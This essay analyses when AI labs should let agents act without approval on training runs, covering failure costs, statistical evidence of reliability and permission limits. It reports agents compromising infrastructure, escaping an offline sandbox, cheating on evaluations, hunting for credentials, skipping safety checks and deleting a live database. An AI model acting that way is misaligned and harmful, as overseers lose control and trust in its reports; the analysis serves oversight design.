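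The episode shows how an agent could handle every incident acceptably and still leave the fault in place. If a run crashes once every thousand steps, restarting it is sensible each time. The restarts would look like a long record of success while the summation function kept producing errors. OpenAI's engineers kept looking for the cause because they thought a run should not have unexplained crashes, even rare ones.

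Looking harder also turns up many false alarms. In the same talk, a staff member estimated that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. An agent that stopped the run at every such sign would waste a lot of compute, but if it learned to ignore them, it might miss a serious fault.

Some silent faults come from tiny numerical errors. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, a blog post that relays a conversation with an unnamed source, claims that GPT-4's training began badly because the chips added up their results in FP16, a number format with limited precision. Above 2,048, FP16 can represent only every second whole number. A program that starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times therefore gets stuck at 2,048, because each further addition rounds back down. (The post puts the sticking point at 1,024, but FP16 can still count in ones there.) The GPT-4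 story is hearsay, but the arithmetic is real. An error like this pushes every affected sum in the same direction, so it accumulates over many steps instead of canceling out as random errors tend to.

A change to the training program can also give the model information that it won't have in use. The same post describes a method in which parts of the network select which tokens to process. Whether a token is selected can depend on later tokens, which aren't available when the model generates text. This leak can make prediction easier during training, so the loss might look healthy or even improve. The post repeats a rumour that the leak explains the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4. The rumour is weak evidence about Llama 4, but the mechanism is a good reason to be careful about who can merge code.

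Hardware can cause the same kind of trouble. Wan and colleagues describe chips that sometimes made calculation errors, and only with certain types of data. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. When a failure produced a clear error message, the company's software usually detected it in about a minute and located it within 15 minutes.

Other silent faults waste time without damaging the model. When machines stop communicating, a job can hang without logging anything new until a timer expires after 30 or 60 minutes. On 100,000 chips, that wait costs between $125,000 and $250,000. Slowdowns are cheaper per hour but can last much longer. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of production clusters in which slowdowns wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would waste about $1.9 million in three days.

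The type of permission therefore matters. An agent that can only restart jobs will mostly make mistakes that show up quickly, while one that can merge code or change data could make a mistake that nobody finds for days, or ever. If nobody ever finds it, the formula gives a loss of zero because the lab discards no work and restarts nothing, even though it ends up with a worse model.

### Time that money cannot buy back

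The last term in the formula, the cost of delay, is the hardest to estimate. If a lab loses forty days of training, it can't recover the time by spending another $240 million, because the replacement run also takes time. The lab could use more chips to go faster, but it may have few to add if the run already uses much of its compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would bring in $5 million a day more than the old one. A forty-day delay would then cost $200 million in revenue, nearly as much as the lost compute, though the loss would be smaller if some customers bought later. The delay would also hold up any research that depends on the new model and give competitors time to release theirs.

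The cost of delay is close to zero for a crash that lasts an hour, because a launch date rarely depends on one hour and a lab that plans for ordinary failures will have allowed for many such delays. This cost matters most when recovery takes weeks, as it did for some of OpenAI's training in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service, which provides the isolated environments used in training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. The agents could disrupt training without controlling a flagship run because many runs shared the system they had affected, and OpenAI could not safely continue until it had secured that system.

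OpenAI's use of compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the reinforcement learning compute for its Astra-class models went to runs to test the new safety and security measures, so the compute in use was not necessarily going to the work OpenAI had planned.

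OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted it on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. That was 39 days after the container service went down, though the run itself may have been delayed for less time, depending on when OpenAI had planned to continue it.

The investigation also used compute. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts' estimate that this compute cost between $4 million and $15 million, or the cost of 16 to 60 hours of the illustrative flagship run. The estimate does not include the value of the delayed training. OpenAI said only that it had "incurred great cost" in making its security changes, which also required substantial engineering work.

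The best numbers are for a separate restriction. On August 7, OpenAI required more secure environments for Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

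These percentages imply that Astra-class work had made up about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute in OpenAI's analysis. They also imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so researchers evidently found other uses for most of the chips.

The formula therefore overstates the compute cost of a long pause if the chips can do other work. Two weeks with 100,000 idle chips would cost $84 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. If other work took up 85% of them, the idle ones would cost about $13 million. The true loss would be between the two, because the substitute work was presumably less valuable, or OpenAI would have been doing it already. Keeping the chips busy also wouldn't bring the paused model any closer to release.

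Moving chips to other projects is much less useful when a run crashes. Engineers keep a flagship run's chips ready for it to restart, and reassigning them for half an hour would make little sense. Moving chips also helps only if the other projects can run. The August restriction applied to one class of models, but the July shutdown took away a service that training in general depended on, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply.

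OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would have started on September 20, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2.

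OpenAI published its compute figures on September 6, so they don't cover this pause. If 100,000 chips had stood idle for 11 days, the cost would have been $66 million, but other work may again have used some of the chips. The suspension of internal use, caused by a fault in one research environment, cut OpenAI's researchers off from the company's best models. This could also have slowed their research, since they now rely on agents for much of their daily work.

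Pauses like these may become more common. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are that they can monitor their models. If he is right, an agent's mistake could stop a flagship run for weeks even if every checkpoint is intact, because the lab would first have to be satisfied that training was safe to resume.

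## How reliable an agent must be before control pays

Letting an agent act without approval saves waiting time, but that time is worth much less than the days or weeks of training that a bad action could destroy. A lab therefore gains from giving an agent control only if the agent very rarely does serious damage, and the lab needs evidence of this before it can decide.

### The break-even failure rate

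Let S be the value of the downtime an agent saves in one incident by acting on its own. Let L be the loss from a damaging action. Let p be the added probability that the agent takes such an action during the incident, over and above the probability that an engineer would have done the same damage. On average, delegation pays when

**S > p × L**

The break-even failure rate is S/L, the value of p at which the two sides are equal. If the agent saves half an hour on a run of 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, S is $125,000.

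| Damaging action | Loss | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Needless restart | $250,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Bad learning rate, corrected after two hours | $750,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Silent fault found after three days | $18 million | 1 in 144 |
| Loss of forty days of work | $240 million | 1 in 1,920 |
| The same, plus $200 million in delayed revenue | $440 million | 1 in 3,520 |

Except in the last row, these rates don't depend on the price of a chip-hour or the number of chips, because changes in either multiply S and L by the same factor. For example, half an hour costs 1/144 as much as three days at any price or chip count.

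An agent that can only restart jobs could do so needlessly in almost half of all incidents and still break even. A tool like SchedMate can therefore be worth using even if about a quarter of its infrastructure labels are wrong. An agent with wider permissions can make several kinds of mistake, so the lab has to multiply the loss from each kind by its probability, add the results, and compare the total with S.

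The break-even rate depends on how much time the agent saves, which varies widely. If it saves two minutes, the median wait before a manual restart on the Lablup cluster, the break-even rate for a three-day silent fault is 1 in 2,160. If it saves seven hours, close to the longest wait there, the rate is about 1 in 10. A lab could therefore sensibly let the same agent act alone at night and require approval during the day.

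*From Detection to Recovery* also gives a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Saving 1.4 hours would put the break-even rate at 1 in 51. But the automatic figure comes from only 12 retry sequences, four of which succeeded, and engineers may have dealt with harder failures.

An agent also has less time to save when the existing automation is good. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on productive training. If a $240 million run did as well, its interruptions would cost about $7.2 million in total, and an agent that eliminated half of that lost time would save $3.6 million. A 20% chance of causing one three-day silent fault would cancel that saving, as would a 1.5% chance of losing forty days of work.

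An agent could save much more by finding silent faults early, since each day of undetected damage on the illustrative run costs $6 million. However, the lab can get most of this benefit from an agent that only observes and diagnoses, because an engineer can act on its warning. Giving the agent control saves only the time the engineer would take to respond.

Engineers make damaging mistakes too, as the 2017 outage at AWS showed. If a lab's engineers caused a three-day silent fault in one of every 500 incidents, an agent could do so in about one of every 112 and still break even. If the agent did less damage than the engineers, the lab should give it control even if it saved no time. A lab would need to know both rates to make this comparison, and its own engineers' damaging mistakes may be too rare to estimate their rate well.

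### How many clean trials a lab would need

Suppose an agent has handled n incidents without a damaging action. If it causes damage with probability p each time, and the incidents are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A lab that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs a record long enough that this chance is only 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so

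**n ≈ 3/p**

Under the statistical rule of three, a lab needs about 430 trials with no damaging actions to show that an agent's rate of such actions is below 1 in 144, and about 5,800 to show that it is below 1 in 1,920. If the agent takes one damaging action during the trials, the requirements rise to about 680 and 9,100. These figures treat the engineers' own rate as negligible.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true rate of damage is 1 in 288 incidents, twice as safe as it needs to be for the three-day fault, it has a 22% chance of handling 430 incidents without damage. Even an agent ten times as safe as necessary would fail about a quarter of the time.

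A lab might decide that 95% confidence is too strict. If it cares only about average cost, it can act as soon as the expected damage falls below the saving. Suppose it starts by treating every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, its expected failure rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). It would then need only 142 clean trials for the three-day fault and 1,918 for the loss of forty days, about a third as many as 95% confidence requires. But a lab has few flagship runs over which to average a $240 million loss, so it has good reason to want more than a favourable average.

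### Where the trials could come from

A large company has plenty of incidents. In three months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 38,236 explicit failures, which gave a clear error message or similar sign, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as jobs that hung or slowed down. At this rate, an agent could encounter 430 incidents in a day and 5,800 in under two weeks.

| Source of incidents | Number observed | Time to reach 430 | Time to reach 5,800 |
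|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all failures | 44,184 in three months | Under a day | 12 days |
| ByteDance, invalid numbers only | 148 in three months | 9 months | 10 years |
| ByteDance, three symptoms in jobs on more than 2,000 chips | 92 in a month | 5 months | 5 years |
| Meta, Llama 3 run | 419 in 54 days | 55 days | 2 years |
| Lablup cluster, 504 chips | 17 in 55 days | 4 years | 51 years |

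The ByteDance total covers 778,135 jobs of all sizes. Familiar failures, namely errors in the software that runs programs on the chips, overloaded processors, and processors that ran out of memory, made up 57% of all incidents, counting deliberate restarts. An agent could build a long record of handling these without ever facing anything like the K2 loss spike. Invalid numbers, which are more similar to that spike, appeared in only 148 incidents.

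Full disks were much more common, at 2,755 incidents. They are a useful test because an agent might respond by deleting checkpoints. It would take about six months to accumulate 5,800 such incidents, but a full disk on a small job rarely puts forty days of work at risk.

Wan and colleagues break down the causes of three symptoms seen over one month in jobs on more than 2,000 chips: 26 hangs, 62 illegal memory accesses and four cases of invalid numbers. Users' code caused 41 of the illegal memory accesses but only five of the hangs, so an agent that had learned to suspect the code would usually be right about illegal memory accesses and usually wrong about hangs. A lab would therefore need to know how reliable the agent is on each symptom.

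Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run had almost enough unexpected interruptions to meet the looser requirement. Meeting the stricter one would take about 14 such runs. Larger runs fail more often. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or about 430 in nine days and 5,800 in four months. But a run that failed that often could hardly wait half an hour for an engineer each time, so fixed rules would have to handle nearly all of the failures, leaving few for the agent.

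Before giving an agent control, a lab can collect evidence of its reliability by asking what it would do in each incident, letting an engineer decide, and recording both answers. This takes little effort, and it would expose an agent that proposed to delete the wrong files. It works less well when the engineer chooses a different remedy, because nobody learns what the agent's choice would have done. The lab also has to wait before it counts a trial as clean, since a silent fault may take days to appear.

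### Why a long record may prove less than it seems to

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the incidents the agent will face later, but trials on small runs often don't. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a storage bottleneck that appeared when training used 60 machines but not in tests on two to four. Five organisations had to combine their monitoring to diagnose it. In the same training effort, processing speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267 when engineers went from 16 machines to 60.

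Wan and colleagues likewise warn that small-scale tests can miss errors in code. Some remedies also stop working as the job grows. On a small job, an agent that can't find the faulty machine can replace every machine, but a job on tens of thousands of chips has too few spares for that. An agent that learned to rely on this remedy would have a clean record on small jobs but couldn't use the remedy on a flagship run.

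The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but results from METR suggest that repeated attempts by one model are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, tested on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

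If we assume it succeeded half the time on those remaining tasks, the correlation ρ between two attempts at the same task is about two-thirds. Under the standard formula for clustered trials, m attempts provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. METR runs each task six times, so its six attempts would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent attempts. Damaging actions may be less closely correlated than ordinary failures, but a lab can't assume that they are. The more than forty restarts that the K2 software made from one checkpoint should count as close to a single trial.

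Some benchmarks now measure consistency directly. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its new Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. This measure is more demanding than average accuracy, but it doesn't show how the model would do on kinds of questions the benchmark didn't include, which is the main worry with rare incidents.

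Copies of one model can also fail together on a live cluster. If they share a flaw in how they decide which files are safe to delete, the same unusual condition could lead all of them to delete the wrong ones. A second copy that checks the first one's work may miss the error for the same reason.

Agents can also earn clean records by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. If a lab scored a similar agent on how quickly a stopped run resumed, the agent might learn to loosen the check that had stopped the run. The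 trial would then look clean even though the fault remained.

A model's record can also go out of date before it is long enough. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.1 Sol, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. A predecessor's record is some evidence that a new model is reliable, but the new model may make different mistakes. If the lab has to restart the count with each model, it may never reach 5,800 clean trials with any of them.

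### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

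For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but extending the curve gives a rough estimate. This assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the chance of success, fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length.

1. Going from 16 hours to 3.1 hours takes log₂(16/3.1), or about 2.37, halvings.
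2. The log-odds are 0 at 50% success, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, so 99% is 3.31 times as far from 50% as 80% is.
3. The 99% horizon is therefore 3.31 × 2.37, or about 7.85, halvings below 16 hours, which makes it about four minutes.
4. If horizons double every four months, 7.85 doublings take about 31 months.

On these assumptions, an agent would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about 30 months after it reached 50%. That is still one failure in 100, which is above the break-even rate for a three-day silent fault. The agent would reach a failure rate of 1 in 144 after 34 months and 1 in 1,920 after 52 months.

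These results are sensitive to the inputs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours for the same model, which would shorten the 31 months to about 27. The 16-hour 50% horizon is a lower bound, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the wait would be about 45 months.

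*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That pace would bring the 31 months down to 28. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the curve has kept its shape, the 99% horizon is now about ten minutes. Faisal adds that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

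All of this extrapolates far beyond the data. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With that much uncertainty in the middle of the curve, estimates at its far end are little more than guesses.

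Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate is a low bar and nobody has results at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR performs about 1,000 runs per model at six per task, which implies roughly 170 tasks. Even if a model succeeded on every task, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.8%, which is too high to confirm 99% reliability. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but it can't yet check.

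More importantly, a failure in METR's tests is usually an unfinished task, not a damaging action. An agent that gives up and wakes an engineer has failed by METR's measure but done little harm to the run. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a list of differences between METR's tasks and real work, in which METR acknowledges that very few of the tasks are punishing and few involve a scarce resource, whereas a flagship run is scarce and punishing. The 31 months could therefore be far too long for an agent that fails safely, or too short for one that does well on clean tasks but behaves recklessly on messy ones.

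Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task agents can complete with 80% success. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He also argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, a doubling time of four months is too optimistic for the kind of work a flagship run involves.

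### Whether the barrier is ability after all

This might seem to be a problem of ability. If so, an agent that ruins one run in 100 isn't good enough yet, and labs will give agents control once better models stop making such mistakes.

This objection is largely right for today's agents. They usually fail to launch a run by themselves, which is enough to explain why a lab supervises them, even without considering blast radius. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March.

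Even OpenAI's 79% success rate on monitoring tasks is of little use for estimating damage, though, because it doesn't show how many of the 21% of failures would be serious. If one in 30 of those failures led to a three-day silent fault, the agent would be almost exactly at the break-even rate, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be well below it.

A lab needs to know three separate things about an agent: whether it can do the task, how often it does damage, and how strong the evidence is that it rarely does damage. An agent that calls an engineer whenever it is unsure may resolve few incidents but never harm a run, while another may resolve 99% of incidents and wreck the run in the other 1%. Better training could improve both agents, so ability and the rate of damage are both part of capability in a broad sense.

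Proving that an agent is reliable depends on the lab's records as well as on the agent. A lab could release a model tomorrow that damages a run only once in 10,000 incidents, and on its first day nobody could distinguish it from a model that does so once in 100. Better models may help to build realistic tests or replay old incidents, so AI progress should make reliability easier to prove. But some faults appear only at full scale, and the lab still has to wait for enough of them or use a lot of compute to create them.

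Suppose an agent has handled 50 serious incidents without damage, and every engineer agrees that it chose the right remedy each time. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. If each failure caused an $18 million silent fault, the expected loss at that rate would be about $1.1 million per incident, nearly nine times the $125,000 the agent saves. The lab could believe that the agent is as good as its engineers and still have a sound reason to require approval, because 50 incidents are too few to prove that the agent is reliable enough.

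This argument has a weakness, because labs don't hold people to the same standard. An engineer who covered one in ten shifts during the Llama 3 run would have seen about 42 interruptions, far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 144. A lab that trusts that engineer but demands thousands of clean trials from an agent must be relying on something other than its count of past incidents. It may know more about how people fail, or it may trust them more than their record justifies.

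A lab can also reduce the amount of proof it needs without changing the agent, by limiting the loss the agent can cause. Since the break-even rate is S/L, the lab needs about 3L/S clean trials, a number proportional to the loss. If the lab prevents the agent from destroying forty days of work, so that the worst it can do is cause a three-day silent fault, the requirement falls from 5,800 trials to 430. If the lab can also find every silent fault within a day, the requirement falls to 144.

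## Limiting what an agent may touch

The most direct way to limit the damage an agent can do is to restrict its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that software checks before carrying out a command.

An agent's permission scope is the set of resources its credentials let it reach and the actions they let it take on each one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. The paper also sets out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The rule is mainly meant to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even to an agent that nobody suspects of bad intentions.

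Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default. If engineers forget to list something an agent may do, the agent gets a refusal and somebody soon notices, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until the agent takes the missing action.

### How the limits work

The first step is to give the agent its own credentials. An agent that works under an engineer's login has all of the engineer's permissions, including those left over from old projects. If the agent has a separate identity, the cluster can apply stricter rules to it, the logs show whether the agent or the engineer made a change, and the lab can cut off the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

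Read-only access lets the agent fetch data but blocks any command that would change something. It is enough for observing and diagnosing. It should cover only existing measurements, because Tencent's engineers found that starting new ones can break a run. It should also exclude files that contain other people's keys.

Permissions can be set to expire. A lab could issue an agent a key for one incident that lapses after an hour, and the agent would have to request another if it needed more time. This prevents usable keys from accumulating in files where an agent might later find them.

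A rate limit blocks an agent's actions beyond a set number. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make things worse. On the illustrative run of 100,000 chips, a limit of four restarts a night would cap the loss from needless restarts at about $1 million. The agent would rarely reach that limit. A cluster of that size might have 16 failures in an eight-hour night, and if fixed rules resolved 98% of them, as on Microsoft's platform, the agent would handle about one every three nights.

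Protected checkpoints sit in storage where files can be added but not deleted or overwritten before a preset date. The lab keeps a second copy under credentials that neither the agent nor the training job holds. This is cheap compared with training. At the K2 team's spacing of one permanent checkpoint per 5,000 steps, a run of 450,000 steps would produce 90. If each took up 13 terabytes, ten times the size of those on the Lablup cluster, and storage cost $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them all would cost about $23,000 a month, the same as six minutes of the illustrative run.

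A lab can also require the agent to try a change on a small job first. Software applies the change to the flagship run only if the small job keeps running and its loss stays within the expected range. This test catches crude mistakes but misses faults that appear only at full scale.

For the riskiest actions, the system can hold a command until a second person approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so that no single accident or deception can open it. An agent that works under the approving engineer's login may be able to approve its own commands, which would remove the protection.

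### A permission table for a flagship run

No frontier lab is known to have published its agent permissions for a flagship run, so the table below is inferred from the cost of each mistake on the illustrative run, where an hour costs $250,000.

| Action | Can the lab undo it? | Worst cost | Sensible level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read existing telemetry | Nothing to undo | Close to zero | Act freely |
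| Start a new measurement | Yes, by restarting | $250,000 for a crash | Act with approval, after a trial on a small job |
| Remove one faulty machine | Yes | $250,000 for a needless restart | Act within fixed limits, up to four a night |
| Restart from the latest checkpoint | Yes | $250,000 | Act within fixed limits, under the same quota |
| Roll back to an older checkpoint | Yes, while the later checkpoints exist | $2.7 million for 5,000 steps | Act within fixed limits, up to 5,000 steps once a night |
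| Change the learning rate | Yes, by a rollback | $750,000 if someone notices in two hours, $18 million in three days | Act with approval |
| Pause the run | Yes | $1.75 million for a seven-hour wait | Act with approval |
| Merge code or change the data | Yes, by a rollback, once someone finds the fault | $18 million after three days, plus $6 million for each further day | Propose |
| Delete checkpoints | No | $240 million | Never granted |
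| Change its own limits or the alarms | Only after the damage | Any of the above | Never granted |

Under these rules, the worst single mistake the agent could make without approval is an unnecessary rollback of 5,000 steps. If acting alone saves half an hour, the break-even failure rate for that mistake is about 1 in 21. A lab would need about 63 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent's rate is below that, compared with about 5,800 if the mistake could lose forty days of work.

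An agent that pauses a run without waking an engineer saves almost nothing, because a paused run's idle chips waste as much money per hour as a damaged run does. Many pauses would also be unnecessary, because alarming signs often turn out to be harmless. It makes more sense for the agent to call an engineer than to pause the run, unless the fault threatens the saved checkpoints or the security of the cluster.

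Old checkpoints must still be deleted when storage fills up. A fixed rule can do this on a schedule, and an engineer can handle the exceptions. The agent could provide most of its help by reporting when the disk is nearly full.

An incident at Anthropic shows why quotas matter on a training cluster. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic doesn't say whose jobs they were. Auto mode, which uses a separate classifier to review each of the coding agent's actions, flagged the commands before they ran. A limit of a few processes at a time would have stopped most of those commands without any need to judge whether they were dangerous.

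### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of stopping to tell someone, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

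The agent then searched for a token, a key that would let it send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as Information Age reports. Crane had not meant to grant this access, but an agent's permission scope includes whatever the credentials it can find allow.

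Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens had full authority. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes mostly restrict which projects or environments a token can reach, rather than what it can do there, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete the service's database.

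A single command was enough to delete the volume. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request directly. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and intervene.

The backups also appeared to be lost. Railway offered daily, weekly and monthly backups, but Crane found that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. He had to restore the service from a three-month-old copy. Frequent backups don't help if one command can delete both the original and the copies.

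Crane wrote his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed that three months of reservations were gone. On April 27, however, he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". These reports all rely on the two companies, but Crane had just attacked Railway in public and had little reason to exaggerate its success. PocketOS therefore probably lost little or no data permanently. The damage was about three days of disruption, during which its customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

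The recovery owed a lot to luck, at least from PocketOS's side. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and presumably used them, but Crane didn't know he could count on this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and now also delays deleting backups.

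If a flagship run stopped and its checkpoints took three days to recover, the idle chips would cost $18 million even if every file were restored. Recovery can also fail. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

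PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's instructions also warned against destructive commands the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what led the agent to delete the volume. It does suggest that the agent had the rules available and deleted the volume anyway.

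A written instruction is part of the text that a model processes before it chooses an action, so it can make a damaging action less likely but can't rule it out. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing." An enforced limit is a check in separate software that refuses a prohibited command whatever the model produces, so it can reduce the size of the loss.

The database-software company Prisma cites a similar, earlier case. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when a team agrees not to change its software. The agent evidently still had write access to the database. An enforced freeze would have made the agent's credentials read-only until the freeze ended.

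Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behaviour inside the company, using examples adapted from its incident log. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another, told to "cancel my job", looked through the cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Each agent was trying to complete its task and treated a barrier as a problem to solve.

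The tendency may get worse as agents become more persistent. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also did not always report accurately what it had done.

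GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This matters for a training run because a refused permission is also an obstacle. OpenAI gave no new launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

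The decision is a rare public example of a lab holding back a model because it was worse at staying within limits, even though it had become better at finishing tasks. However, the decision concerned a release to customers, and OpenAI didn't say whether it also restricted the model's access to the company's own training runs.

Enforced limits can also fail. The research model that led OpenAI to pause training in September was supposed to work offline, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that translates web addresses. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. A lab therefore has to test that its limits work and make sure someone acts quickly on alerts.

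### Whether good scoping removes the reluctance

If the right permissions can make a dangerous agent harmless, a lab that has set them properly might have no reason to withhold control. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that disasters like these are failures of tools, not agents. He is writing for Prisma, which sells database tools, but others partly agree. SQLServerCentral's *Limit the Blast Radius* blames the PocketOS deletion on a hole people had left in the system's design, and recommends separate roles and rights for agents.

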